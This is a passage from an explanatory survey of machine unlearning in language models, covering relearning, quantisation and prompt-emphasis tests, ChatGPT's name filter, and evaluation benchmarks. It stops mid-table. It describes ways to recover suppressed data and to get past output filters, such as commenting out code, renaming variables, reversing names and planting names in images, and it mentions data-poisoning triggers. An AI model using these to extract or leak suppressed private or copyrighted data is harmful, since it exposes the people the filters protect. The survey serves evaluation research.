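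Training the same probes on a retrained model would show how much they can recover from such clues. TOFU and MUSE both supply retrained models, but the team mainly compares the probes, the original model and the unlearned models' own outputs. There is some indirect evidence that the results don't come from the probes alone, because fresh probes recovered much less from a model the team had trained specifically to defeat probes.

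A fact that a probe can reliably detect may still have no effect on the model's behaviour, because later layers may not use the numbers that encode it. To find out, researchers would have to alter those numbers and see whether the answer changes. If the fact is unused, its presence makes no difference to someone who uses a chatbot through a website, but someone who downloads the model can attach a new output layer to read it, as the team did.

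### Comparing the overall pattern of activations

Xu and colleagues, whose theory of small changes near the output appeared earlier, measured how far unlearning moves a model's activations as a whole. One of their tools is centred kernel alignment (CKA). It takes a set of prompts and, for each model, measures how similar the activations are for every pair of prompts, after subtracting the average activation. This gives a table of similarities K for the original model and a table K′ for the unlearned one. The score is

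CKA = Σ K(i, j) K′(i, j) / √(Σ K(i, j)² × Σ K′(i, j)²)

where each sum runs over all pairs of prompts i and j. A score of 1 means that the two models group the prompts in the same way, and a score of 0 means that the groupings are unrelated.

The other main tool, principal component analysis (PCA), finds the directions in which activations vary most from prompt to prompt. PCA similarity is the cosine of the angle between the leading directions of the original and unlearned models, so it is 1 if unlearning hasn't changed that direction. PCA shift measures how far the average activation has moved, using the original model's two leading directions as axes. The mean PCA distance averages this movement over all layers.

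Xu and colleagues first made Yi-6B, a public model with six billion parameters, unlearn a single batch of research abstracts and computer code. With gradient ascent at the lowest learning rate, accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9 to 65.4 per cent. PCA similarity and CKA, which compare the model's internal representations before and after unlearning, stayed close to 1 in every layer. For most unlearning methods, one round of training on the forget set brought accuracy back to within three points of the original. The team concluded that the forgetting was superficial and that the model's internal structure remained largely intact.

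They also describe the damage to the retain set as modest, at 2 to 5 per cent, but gradient ascent lowered retain accuracy by 11.5 to 16 points, depending on the learning rate.

A CKA score close to 1 can't show that a particular fact has survived. Suppose one number in a model's hidden state is +1 for each of 50 people born in Bergen, including Lena Ortiz, and −1 for each of 50 people born in Oslo. A developer sets the number to 0 for Ortiz only. It no longer encodes where she was born, but CKA between the original and edited values is still 0.99, almost the same as if nothing had been removed.

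Low scores are more informative, because a sharp fall in CKA or a large shift in the average activation shows that unlearning has changed much more than a few facts. The evidence that the abstracts and code remained in Yi-6B comes mostly from the relearning test, which also has problems.

### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

A relearning test gives an unlearned model a short period of further training and checks whether the lost knowledge returns. Xu and colleagues use it to sort forgetting into four kinds. For any set of tasks T, they calculate two drops in performance E:

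drop after unlearning = E(original, T) − E(unlearned, T)

drop after relearning = E(original, T) − E(relearned, T)

Forgetting is catastrophic if the first drop is large on both the forget set and the retain set, and reversible if the second drop is close to zero on the forget set. A developer wants forgetting that is neither catastrophic nor reversible. The team sets no exact thresholds and says that suitable ones would depend on the method and the task.

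Xu and colleagues (ICML 2026) compared six unlearning methods: gradient ascent alone and with two kinds of retain loss, NPO alone and with one kind, and training on random labels. They tried to remove abstracts and code from Yi-6B, and mathematics problems from Qwen2.5 7B. Some runs involved a single removal request, and others as many as 100 in succession, as a company might receive over several years.

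The table shows Yi-6B's accuracy after 100 requests. Before unlearning, it was 78.9 per cent on the forget set and 65.5 per cent on the retain set. Learning rates are in millionths. The relearning data was the whole forget set.

| Method | Learning rate | Forget: unlearned | Forget: relearned | Retain: unlearned | Retain: relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 3 | 16.8 | 80.8 | 14.4 | 65.2 |
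| Gradient ascent | 5 | 9.1 | 80.0 | 6.2 | 65.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 30 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| NPO | 5 | 51.0 | 82.7 | 52.3 | 65.5 |
| NPO | 30 | 37.8 | 57.0 | 37.9 | 45.6 |
| Random labels | 5 | 0.1 | 80.8 | 0.4 | 65.3 |
| Random labels | 30 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 0.0 | 2.8 |

Training on random labels left the model with almost no accuracy at either learning rate. After relearning, one model was back to normal and the other was still useless, so accuracy after unlearning didn't show which kind of forgetting had occurred. No company would release any of these models, because they had also lost much or all of their accuracy on the retain set. The experiment's clearest result is that a model can lose almost all its accuracy and still be recoverable.

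The mathematics results were similar but more severe. After six requests with gradient ascent at a learning rate of 3, Qwen's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell from 80.1 per cent to zero. Relearning raised it to 83.2 per cent. After 100 requests at a rate of 5, which Yi-6B had survived, Qwen scored zero even after relearning. GSM8K measures general skill at mathematics, so these scores are better evidence of damage than of whether Qwen forgot the listed problems.

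Xu and colleagues found much the same pattern in several newer models. They also tried four other methods, including RMU and UNDIAL, on abstracts and code. At the two lower learning rates, relearning brought forget accuracy back to 72 to 80 per cent for all four.

Membership inference was misleading for the most damaged models. At the highest learning rate, gradient ascent lowered the attack's AUC from about 71 per cent to 26 per cent, and relearning raised it to 74.5 per cent. Yet the model still predicted only about 2 per cent of the forget set correctly. The attack compares forget-set texts with other texts, so relearning can make the forget set relatively more familiar to the model without restoring the model's ability to predict it.

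### Predicting which kind of forgetting has occurred

Xu and colleagues suggest the mean PCA distance as a warning sign, which could help show whether forgetting is reversible without a relearning test. For gradient ascent on Yi-6B, the mean distance before relearning was 9.6 and 11.5 at the two lower learning rates, where the model later recovered, and 133 at the highest, where it didn't.

However, these distances are not comparable across models and methods. In another run, Yi-6B recovered fully from a distance of 31.7. Qwen3 14B recovered from 40.4. Llama 3 8B Instruct had moved a distance of only 1.3 after heavy unlearning with NPO, but relearning raised its forget accuracy only from 20.6 to 43.6 per cent. A developer would have to calibrate the measure for each model and method using relearning tests.

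The team came closest to the ideal outcome by combining WAGLE, which updates only the most influential parameters, with gradient ascent and a retain loss. Yi-6B's forget accuracy fell from 78.9 to 37.8 per cent, and relearning on half of the retain set raised it only to 46.9. In a second run, it fell to 27.8, and relearning on unrelated text raised it to 31.5.

Xu and colleagues call this forgetting "seemingly irreversible", and they are right to qualify it. They gave these models no examples from the forget set during relearning, although a tenth of that set had been enough to restore performance in their main experiments. Retain accuracy also fell by 10 to 14 points, a large drop for a result they classify as non-catastrophic.

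### What further training restores and what it teaches

If a company trains its chatbot on a web page that gives Dr Hale's address, the chatbot may start giving out the address whether or not it knew it before. Relearning on the forget set therefore can't show by itself that the information was still in the model. Xu and colleagues partly address this by comparing three sources of relearning text. The table shows Yi-6B's accuracy on the forget set after 100 rounds of gradient ascent had reduced it to zero.

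| Amount of text, relative to the forget set | From the forget set | From the retain set | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 30% | 75.8 | 11.2 | 6.5 |
| 60% | 77.1 | 45.2 | 38.8 |
| 100% | 79.2 | 75.9 | 65.7 |

In the last row, relearning on text unrelated to the forget set restored most of the lost accuracy. Much of that recovery may be the return of ordinary language skill, which makes it weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it first appears. Accuracy on abstracts and code is presumably the share of next tokens that the model predicts correctly. A model that was never trained on a particular abstract can still predict many of its words, because it was trained on other English text, including other abstracts. Yi-6B had lost even that ability, and relearning would also restore it in a model that retained nothing from the forget set.

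A retrained model's accuracy on the forget set would show how much leftover memory had come back. If it scored 65 per cent, the result with unrelated text would not be evidence of leftover memory, whereas a score of 40 would mean that a good deal had returned. Xu and colleagues' main comparisons do not include a retrained model.

The first row is harder to explain as a return of general skill, because a small sample of the forget set restored most of the lost accuracy, including on texts outside the sample, while the same amount of other text restored none of it. Some of this recovery may come from similar form, since the forget set's texts resemble one another. Xu and colleagues cite recent work in which recovery depended more on similar sentence structure than on a shared topic.

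In several runs, relearned models scored higher on the forget set than the original model had. After NPO, for example, the relearned model scored 82.7 per cent, compared with 78.9 for the original. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning can sharpen the features connected with the forgotten text, acting as a form of data augmentation. A simpler possible explanation is that relearning trained the model again on the same text used to test it. The original model might have improved as much with the same extra training.

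*Do LLMs Really Forget?* provides clearer evidence that relearning teaches a model new information as well as restoring what it had retained. After unlearning MUSE's news articles, each model was trained for 75 steps on a small part of the forget set. SAM is a version of NPO designed to resist relearning. The verbatim score measures how closely the model continues the articles, and the factual score measures how well it answers questions about them.

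| Model | Verbatim: before | Verbatim: after | Factual: before | Factual: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.3 | – | 63.7 | – |
| GradDiff | 22.5 | 73.2 | 53.4 | 57.1 |
| SimNPO | 13.9 | 78.9 | 47.1 | 52.7 |
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.5 | 41.3 | 50.1 |
| SAM | 0.0 | 41.3 | 42.3 | 50.1 |

After relearning, the GradDiff and SimNPO models recited the articles better than the original model did. At least part of this improvement must have come from the extra training, so NPO's rise from 0.3 to 41.5 may also reflect both retained memory and new learning. The factual scores rose much less and stayed below the original model's. The model that the team trained to defeat probes reached a verbatim score of 26.8, about 35 per cent below SAM's, although the paper's text gives the difference as 61 per cent.

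A better experiment would separate the facts used for relearning from those used in the test. Suppose the company trains its chatbot on the addresses of 50 other dentists, and it then starts to give Dr Hale's address as well. Nobody could work out that address from the other 50. Deeb and Roger used this kind of separation in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024).

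Even then, the training may make the chatbot more willing to name a street when someone asks about a dentist, and it will sometimes guess correctly. The quantity that matters is

relearning advantage = score of the unlearned model − score of the retrained model

with both models receiving the same further training. If the chatbot gives the right address for 60 per cent of the untested dentists it once knew, and a model that never knew them manages 3 per cent, nearly all the recovered addresses must have been in the weights. If both manage 3 per cent, the test has found nothing. A low result for the unlearned model alone would be less conclusive, because unlearning might have damaged its ability to learn.

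### Rounding the weights

Companies often store a model's weights at lower precision to save memory. This process, called quantisation, rounds each weight to the nearest value on a coarse grid. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, compared with 256 for an 8-bit number. If the weights lie between −1 and 1 and the values are evenly spaced, the gap between neighbouring values is about 0.13 with 4 bits and 0.008 with 8.

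Compressing a model by rounding its weights can undo unlearning, because unlearning often changes each weight very little. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.510 to 0.512, both values round to 0.467 with 4 bits, so the compressed model has the same value for that weight as a compressed copy of the original. A change of 0.002 makes a weight round to a different value only about 1.5 per cent of the time with 4 bits, compared with about 26 per cent with 8.

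If the suppression of a fact depends on ten such weights, there is an 86 per cent chance that 4-bit rounding cancels all ten changes. With 8-bit rounding, the chance is about 5 per cent. Suppression that depends on a million weights is more likely to survive in some form. With 4-bit rounding, about 15,000 of them would cross a rounding boundary and move by a whole step, and on average these larger moves add up to as much as the million small ones did. Whether rounding restores a fact therefore depends on how many weights unlearning changed as well as how small the changes were.

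According to Xu and colleagues' summary of *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), rounding a model's weights to a few bits restored its behaviour on the forget set without any access to that data. Rounding is therefore a cleaner test than relearning of what the model retained, because it can't teach the model anything. It can still change how often the model guesses correctly, so the results should be compared with those of a retrained model rounded in the same way.

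When Xu and colleagues applied 4-bit rounding to Yi-6B after 100 rounds of gradient ascent, forget accuracy stayed at zero, but relearning restored it to 78.2 per cent. This is consistent with the earlier result, because the 100 rounds had changed the weights enough to destroy the model's general ability, and rounding can't reverse changes that large. A developer who keeps the changes small to protect the retain set may be more exposed to recovery through rounding.

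### Emphasising words in the question

Zhang and Qian's team tried to recover answers without changing a single weight. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, tested six methods on three models with up to 14 billion parameters. They read no activations. To find out which words in a prompt a model relies on, they removed one at a time and recalculated the probability of its answer:

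contribution of a word = log p(answer | full prompt) − log p(answer | prompt without the word)

They averaged the log-probabilities over the answer's tokens. Words with large positive contributions are the ones that most support the answer.

One question was about the pay rise that nurses and other health workers in Scotland accepted from April 2023. The original model gave the correct figure, 6.5 per cent, and relied on words such as "rise" and "Scotland". After unlearning, it answered 7 per cent and relied on other words. Across the news questions, the words the model relied on stayed largely the same in about 70 per cent of cases when it still answered correctly, but in 35 per cent when it no longer did. For the hazardous biology questions, the figures were much closer, at 24 and 18 per cent.

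Zhang and colleagues conclude that unlearning works by disrupting the model's focus on the key words. But the change in focus could instead be a result of losing the fact, because they measured which words supported whatever answer the model gave, and a wrong answer will often depend on different words from the right one.

They then added a short instruction to each question that emphasised the words the original model had relied on. The table shows the share of apparently forgotten answers that came back, averaged over the six methods, alongside the share that came back with repeated sampling.

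| Questions | Repeated sampling | Emphasised words |
|---|---|---|
| News | 34% | 51% |
| Harry Potter | 15% | 31% |
| Hazardous biology | 31% | 54% |

The weights didn't change, so the instruction can't have taught the model the answers. But the team tried different combinations of words for each question, and they appear to have counted an answer as recovered if any combination worked. On a question with four options, random guessing has a 44 per cent chance of being right at least once in two attempts and 58 per cent in three. The biology figure is therefore weak evidence of stored knowledge. The news and Harry Potter questions are harder to guess, but the study doesn't report how often a retrained model would answer them correctly under the same treatment.

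Using this method also requires the original model, to identify the words, and some way of recognising the right answer. As a test of removal, it shows at most that some failures come from how the model processes the question. Xu and colleagues tried to restore their heavily damaged Yi-6B by rewording the prompts or adding examples, with almost no effect.

### When the retrained model also fails

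One study of image classifiers did include a retrained model, and the information seemed to come back there too. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a public network, pretrained on a large collection of images, to recognise ten classes. They then used 12 methods to make it forget one of them, such as birds. For the method they call retraining, they went back to the pretrained network and fine-tuned it on only the other nine classes.

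To look for traces of the missing class, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They picked out the features most specific to birds. For each one, they took its value o in the original model and its value u in the unlearned model, and replaced u with

u + α(o − u)

Setting α to 1 would return the feature to its original value. They set α to 10, which moves the feature ten times as far. If the unlearned model then classified pictures of birds as birds, they concluded that unlearning had suppressed the class without deleting it.

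The table shows accuracy on birds before the change and after it, when they made it at each of three layers.

| Method | Before | Layer 8 | Layer 9 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from the pretrained network | 0% | 95.7% | 99.6% | 99.4% |
| Random labels | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SSD, which weakens selected weights | 1.3% | 2.2% | 26.4% | 48.3% |
| EU-K, which resets and retrains some layers | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

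Jang and colleagues conclude that features from pretraining survive retraining, and that reliable deletion requires structural changes such as resetting layers. The first conclusion is plausible, since the pretrained network had already learned to distinguish many kinds of object. But if the deletion request covers only the bird pictures used in fine-tuning, the retrained model is the correct result of removal. If a test finds almost complete restoration in that model, it can't be used to distinguish a failed method from a perfect one.

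The test also supplies much of the information it is meant to detect. The values of o come from the original model, which still recognises birds, and setting α to 10 exaggerates them. A high score shows that the later layers respond to inserted bird features, but not necessarily that the model would produce those features from a picture. Likewise, EU-K's score of zero may mean only that the new layers no longer connect the features with the label "bird". In the Enron experiment, retraining the last layers still left traces of rare emails. Jang and colleagues themselves warn that sparse autoencoders can find features even in networks with random weights.

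If the request covers every bird picture the network was trained on, the retrained model is the wrong reference, because its pretraining included birds. The right control would be a network pretrained without them. Invented data avoids this problem in language models. TOFU's fictitious authors appear in no model's pretraining data, so a researcher only has to leave them out of fine-tuning to get the control. Dr Hale's address, however, may be in the pretraining text. A control without it would then have to be trained from random weights, which takes the computation that unlearning is supposed to avoid.

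## Deployed systems that block strings, and when blocking is enough

A filter that blocks any reply containing a listed string, such as a person's name or a long run of someone else's code, requires no training, takes effect at once and is easy to reverse. Some widely used products have had such a filter, and for some purposes it is enough.

### Names that ChatGPT would not print

In late November 2024, people noticed that OpenAI's ChatGPT could not output the name "David Mayer". When a user asked who he was, the reply stopped partway and disappeared, and an error message took its place, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn't Say the Name 'David Mayer'* (2024). The same happened with several other names, including Brian Hood, an Australian mayor; Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain, American law professors; and Guido Scorza, an Italian lawyer who tests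 data protection rules on himself.

Ars Technica reported in *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) that the names caused no trouble in OpenAI's API, through which other companies' software uses its models. This suggests that the block was in the ChatGPT product rather than in the weights, and Ars Technica described it as a hard-coded filter on the model's output. 404 Media found that ChatGPT also failed when asked to read "reyam divad" from right to left. A filter that only searched the user's question for the name would have missed that request, but a filter on the reply would catch the name as the model wrote it out. Rewording a question, which defeats many trained penalties, doesn't defeat an output filter if the answer has to contain the listed string.

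OpenAI first said that ChatGPT might withhold some information about people to protect their privacy. It later said that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and it lifted that block in early December. The other names still produced errors at that point, according to The New York Times' *Why Wouldn't ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor's Name?* (2024). OpenAI declined to discuss individual cases.

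Ars Technica traces the practice to Hood. ChatGPT had falsely claimed that he went to prison for bribery, when he had exposed the misconduct. He threatened to sue, and in April 2023 OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. Ars Technica first noticed the block on his name a few months later. This plausibly explains the block on Hood's name, but it explains the whole list less well, because Zittrain said he had never asked for a block, and ChatGPT would still print the name of Mark Walters, a radio host who had sued OpenAI for defamation. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* criticises the Ars Technica account as speculation, though it also suggests that OpenAI responded to one man's deletion request by adding his name to the list.

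Blocking a name can cause both over-forgetting and under-forgetting. A teacher with a pupil called David Mayer couldn't have used ChatGPT to sort a class list, because the filter blocked the name regardless of whom it referred to. A filter for "Brian Hood" wouldn't stop the false bribery story if the model referred to him only by his office and his town.

The filter also gave outsiders a way to interfere with other people's sessions. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, showed that an image containing "David Mayer" in faint lettering was enough to end a chat. Ars Technica pointed out that a website owner might keep ChatGPT from reading a page by adding one of the names to it.

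### What an exact-match filter lets through

By 2022, GitHub's Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, had a similar filter that users could turn on to block suggestions matching public code. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, tested it with a famous function from the video game Quake that quickly computes one divided by a square root. With the filter on, Copilot did not complete the function from its opening lines.

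The team then put a "#" in front of each line, which marks a comment in Python, and Copilot reproduced the whole function as comments. Changing the variable names in the prompt to French also got past the filter, because Copilot used French names in the rest of the function and the text no longer matched the original. Even without a disguised prompt, Copilot sometimes changed a capital letter, a spelling or some spacing when given the start of a widely copied text, and the near-copy passed the filter.

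GitHub hadn't published how its filter worked, except that it looked for overlaps of about 150 characters. Ippolito and colleagues therefore built a stricter one, MemFree, for models whose training text is public. Before the model adds a token, MemFree checks whether that token would complete a run of n tokens found in the training data (they used n = 10). If so, it sets the token's probability to zero and the model chooses from the others.

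MemFree stores the runs in a Bloom filter because searching 800 gigabytes of text at every step would be far too slow. A Bloom filter is a compact data structure that can be checked for any stored item without misses, though it occasionally gives a false positive. Leaving out runs that weren't repeated in the training data reduced the filter's size from 40.5 to 1.6 gigabytes.

A model can satisfy this filter by changing one token in ten. Suppose it has memorised a passage and, given the opening as a prompt, would reproduce the next 50 tokens exactly. MemFree blocks the first token, because it would complete a run of ten that began in the prompt. After the model outputs a substitute, it can copy the next nine tokens exactly, since any run of ten that ends in one of them includes the substitute. The filter then blocks the eleventh token, and the pattern repeats. Over the 50 tokens, the model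 needs only five substitutes, and the other 45 tokens can match the original. If the substitutes are changes such as "&" for "and", the reader still gets the passage.

Real models don't always return to the passage after a substitution. Ippolito and colleagues ran MemFree on four GPT-Neo models of 125 million to 6 billion parameters. They gave each model 50 tokens from its training data and compared the next 50 it generated with the real continuation using BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for overlap in short runs of words. MemFree lowered the similarity at every model size, especially for passages that occurred many times in the training data. The average score with the filter on was about 0.6 at every size.

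The team counted a continuation as approximately memorised if it scored above 0.75, so the average output fell below that threshold. Some outputs were still close copies with only a few tokens changed, and many of these were lists of numbers. In 0.16 per cent of cases, the filter raised the similarity by more than 0.1, because the substitute happened to lead the model back towards the original. In a separate test without a filter, the team found up to twice as many memorised passages when it included near-copies as when it counted only exact copies, and an exact-match filter would let the additional passages through.

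The team chose the threshold of 0.75 by reading examples, and they warn that it can count too many passages or too few. They also deliberately included many test passages that appear often in the training data, so the figures don't show how often an ordinary user would get a near-copy.

MemFree's protection is uneven as well as incomplete. In these experiments the Bloom filter held only runs that occurred at least ten times. This threshold is reasonable for limiting the total amount of copied text, since models are more likely to memorise repeated text, but it leaves a private email that occurs once unprotected. In their Enron experiment, Wei and colleagues found that unusual details in such emails leave the clearest traces. Operators also have to keep adding rules as people find ways around the existing ones. By the end of 2024, according to Ars Technica, ChatGPT refused requests to repeat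 text "forever", a trick that Google researchers had used to extract training data.

### A false story with no source to delete

Some deletion requests concern text that was never in the training data. According to a complaint by noyb (2025), a privacy group in Vienna, ChatGPT invented a criminal history for Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen from Trondheim in Norway, when he asked it who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons and tried to murder the third, and that a court had sentenced him to 21 years in prison. Nobody has ever accused Holmen of a crime, but the reply correctly gave his home town and the number of his sons.

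The complaint relies on the accuracy principle in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires companies to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate personal data. In it, noyb asks Norway's data protection authority to make OpenAI delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model until it gives accurate results about Holmen. Ireland's data protection authority had taken over as lead regulator by the end of June 2025, and noyb's case page still listed the complaint as pending in early 2026.

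The retraining standard is little help to Holmen. If no document contains the murder story, there is no forget set, and a model retrained on the same data might generate the story again. Removing every page that mentions him could make matters worse, because the model would have even less information about him. He needs the output to change, and fine-tuning a model until it stops producing a particular story is close to token-level suppression.

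But a block on his name wouldn't give him what the complaint asks for either, because it would stop ChatGPT from giving the false story in reply to his question without putting an accurate answer in its place. Turley, also the subject of an invented scandal, told The New York Times that it was "chilling" for academics to be falsely named and then "effectively erased" once someone raised the error.

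An earlier complaint from noyb, covered by Fortune (2024), had already raised OpenAI's difficulty in correcting its models. Maartje de Graaf, a lawyer at noyb, argued that "the technology has to follow the legal requirements, not the other way around." If regulators fully accept that argument, a company that can neither correct nor remove what its model says about a person may have no lawful way to let the model talk about that person. A name filter would then be the minimum the company has to do, and it might not be enough.

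### Whether the weights themselves hold a copy

A filter is a better legal defence if liability depends only on what a model shows its users. If memorised text in the weights is itself a copy, a filter leaves that copy in place. In November 2025, two courts reached different conclusions about whether a model's weights can be a copy. In GEMA v OpenAI, a case about German song lyrics, the Munich Regional Court held that lyrics memorised in a model's weights were copies under German copyright law. In Getty Images v Stability AI, the High Court in London held that an image generator's weights were not an infringing copy, because they didn't store the images. Both are first-instance rulings, and they dealt with different kinds of model under different statutes.

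In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, said that whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous should be judged case by case. The model counts as anonymous only if people are very unlikely to extract that data from it or obtain it through questions, using any means they could reasonably be expected to use. An output filter helps with questions but doesn't prevent extraction by someone who has the weights, so tests of a model's internals could matter to regulators as well as researchers.

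Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), a large group of computer scientists and lawyers, write in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that it is still under debate whether the right to erasure applies to trained models at all. They see some support for suppression in a 2019 EU Court of Justice judgment on Google's search engine. The court required Google to hide certain links from people who searched for a person's name in the EU, but did not necessarily require it to delete the underlying data. Google's measures had to "effectively prevent or, at the very least, seriously discourage" users from reaching the links.

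That wording would suit a chatbot filter, since it allows for some people getting round the measure. But the Google case was about which national versions of the search engine had to hide the links, and nobody asked the court about trained models. Bogen and colleagues expect regulators to judge suppression by whether a company made a reasonable effort, which they could assess by having experts try to extract the hidden information.

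### The case for blocking

In many cases the harm comes only from disclosure. If Dr Hale is afraid that a stranger will turn up at her practice, she needs the chatbot not to give out the address. Whether the weights still contain it matters only if someone can get at them. A person who uses the chatbot through a website can't attach a probe, round the weights or train the model further, and asking 128 times doesn't help if a filter checks every reply for the string. Even Yoon and colleagues, who object to calling such blocking unlearning, accept that it often meets this need.

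Blocking also takes far less time and computation than retraining. A company can add a string to a filter the same day it receives a deletion request. Thousands of people may ask a company to delete their data, and privacy laws often set deadlines of weeks. The company could handle these requests in batches, but each batch would still require a full retraining.

Even retraining a model might not stop the output. The image generator CommonCanvas was trained only on images with Creative Commons licences, which allow reuse, so its training data contained no unlicensed pictures of Mickey Mouse. Bogen and colleagues found that it could still draw something that looks like him, probably because people had shared their own photographs from places such as Disney World. Similarly, they note that a model retrained without one person's records might still infer that person's health from the records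 of similar people, if a user supplies an age and an address in the prompt. A filter may therefore prevent such outputs better than perfect removal of the data would.

In their survey, Ren and colleagues ask whether true removal is necessary or even achievable. They suggest that the answer depends on the purpose, since data protection law may demand removal, while keeping harmful knowledge from users may require only suppression. Purpose alone doesn't settle the question, because the Google judgment accepted a form of suppression for a privacy right, and suppression offers little protection against the misuse of hazardous knowledge once anyone can download the model. Who can access the weights and what the company claims to have done matter at least as much.

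### Is the retrained model the right reference?

These arguments also raise doubts about using the retrained model as the standard, and Yoon and colleagues answer several of them. One objection is that nobody can afford to retrain a very large model. They reply that matching a retrained model is still a different goal from a cheaper one, even if it is expensive. A researcher who can't retrain can compare against a substitute and say what it leaves out. The substitute might be a smaller model retrained without the data, or a version of the original saved before the developer added the data.

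Another objection is that a retrained model may guess wrongly, or answer correctly from another source, when the requester would prefer no answer. Yoon and colleagues accept both as normal results of removing only the influence of some data. They consider making the model decline such questions a separate policy choice for the developer.

Some researchers would prefer to keep "unlearning" as a general term and add a qualifier, as in "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning". Yoon and colleagues call this a reasonable compromise if each qualifier has its own guarantee and test. Those who replied largely concede the practical case for blocking, and most of the remaining disagreement is about what companies and researchers may call it.

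Bogen and colleagues raise a more basic difficulty, which a change of terms doesn't resolve. The definition requires a precisely specified forget set, and many requests don't include one. If a man asks a company to remove pictures of him from an image generator's training data, the company has to decide whether that covers family photographs or street scenes with him in the background. A request to remove Spider-Man might or might not cover people in Halloween costumes. Two developers could make different choices, retrain faithfully, and end up with different reference models for the same request, so the retraining standard is objective only after someone has decided what the forget set includes.

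Two models trained on identical data can, by chance, answer the same question differently, which makes the comparison harder still. Bogen and colleagues raise this point about copyright trials, where a company might retrain a model without an artist's work to show that the work didn't cause a disputed picture. Comparing distributions of models, as the formal definition requires, would mean retraining several times.

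### When blocking works and when it doesn't

Blocking works best for a fixed string in a service that a company runs itself. A phone number suits this well because people write it in only a few ways. A filter can strip out spaces and punctuation before it compares the digits, and the operator can add the spelled-out number to the blocklist. Dr Hale's mobile number could be fairly safe behind this filter. Her address would be less safe, since the chatbot can direct a stranger there on the number 12 bus without naming the street.

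A filter is much less suitable for a fictional character or an artist's style. No program can decide which pictures are similar enough to Spider-Man to infringe copyright, since courts judge this case by case. A filter for such pictures will probably also block parodies and other lawful uses. It has to recognise Spider-Man, and its developers most likely trained it to do so on pictures of him, so the complete system still holds the information even if they have removed it from the generator. Similarly, the operator of a privacy filter may have to keep a phone number to block it.

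Once a company releases a model's weights, it can't make anyone run the filter. A penalty trained into the weights remains in the released model, but as the relearning experiments showed, brief further training can often undo it. A hosted service carries the same risk if customers can fine-tune the model and use the result without the filter.

Blocking also can't support a claim that a company has deleted someone's data. The person may object to the use of their data without consent, whether or not the model repeats it. Bogen and colleagues point out that hiding the output may be irrelevant to that complaint. They also note that retraining without the data could resolve it, even if the model can still guess the same facts from other people's data. A company that answers a deletion request with a filter should say so, because the person may otherwise believe that the data has been deleted.

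A filter helps least when the training data taught the model a general ability or habit. Yoon and colleagues give the example of data poisoning, in which an attacker plants examples in the training data so that the model misbehaves whenever a prompt contains a chosen trigger. The harmful reply need not repeat anything from the planted examples, so blocking their text leaves the attack intact. Retraining the model without those examples would remove the habit. Yoon and colleagues summarise tests by Pawelczyk and colleagues in which existing unlearning methods often failed to remove it, even though the forget set consisted entirely of the poisoned examples.

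## How evaluations miss incomplete and uneven removal

A developer who claims to have removed information, and not just blocked it, needs a test that distinguishes the two. Most of the usual tests check only whether the model has stopped giving the expected answer. A model can pass such a test because it has lost the information, because it blocks the answer, or because it can no longer write a sentence.

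### Three scores and two replies

TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, scores answers in three main ways. ROUGE-L measures how many words of the reference answer reappear in the same order. Answer probability is the probability that the model gives to the whole reference answer, converted to a typical value per token. The truth ratio compares the correct answer with wrong ones of the same form:

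R = (average over wrong answers w of p(w | q)^(1/|w|)) / p(a | q)^(1/|a|)

Here q is the question, a is a reworded version of the correct answer, and |a| is its length in tokens. The wrong answers match a except for the fact, so for Lena Ortiz they might replace "Bergen" with "Oslo" or "Stavanger". If the correct version scores 0.8 per token and the wrong ones average 0.2, R is 0.25. A model that hasn't stored the fact should assign the right and wrong versions about equal probability, which puts R near 1. According to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025), the ratio can reveal both under-forgetting and over-forgetting, since a model that avoids the correct answer has a ratio well above 1.

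Li and colleagues, who studied the squeezing effect in unlearning, report max(0, 1 − R) instead, so a lower number means more forgetting on all three scores. They give two replies from Llama 3.2 1B after unlearning 10 per cent of TOFU, one to a question about the jobs of Takashi Nakamura's parents and the other to a question about the language Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes in.

| Reply | Probability | ROUGE-L | Inverted truth ratio |
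|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent: "always", repeated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| NPO: "She mainly writes in English." | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Question about language, before unlearning | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.63 |

The string of "always" gets a perfect score on all three measures. The inverted truth ratio can't reveal the problem because it turns every value of R above 1 into zero, so a model with no preference between right and wrong answers gets the same score as one that gives wrong answers 50 times the probability of right ones.

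NPO's reply gives the fact the question asked for, but all three scores fall sharply. The original answer was "Hsiao Yun-Hwa typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience". The new reply repeats only "writes", "in" and "English", about a fifth of the original's words. ROUGE-L gives "English", the word that answers the question, no more weight than "typically". If the model had repeated the original sentence but changed "English" to "Mandarin", the answer would have been wrong but scored about 0.93, because it would have kept 13 of the 14 words (counting the two halves of "Yun-Hwa" separately).

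This reply shows that the scores can fall without any change in what the reader learns. It doesn't prove that the model remembers the author, because English is an easy guess.

### What the four benchmarks compare

Yoon and colleagues examined what each of the main benchmarks measures. The table shows how far each one relies on the retrained model.

| Benchmark | What counts as success | Role of the retrained model |
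|---|---|---|
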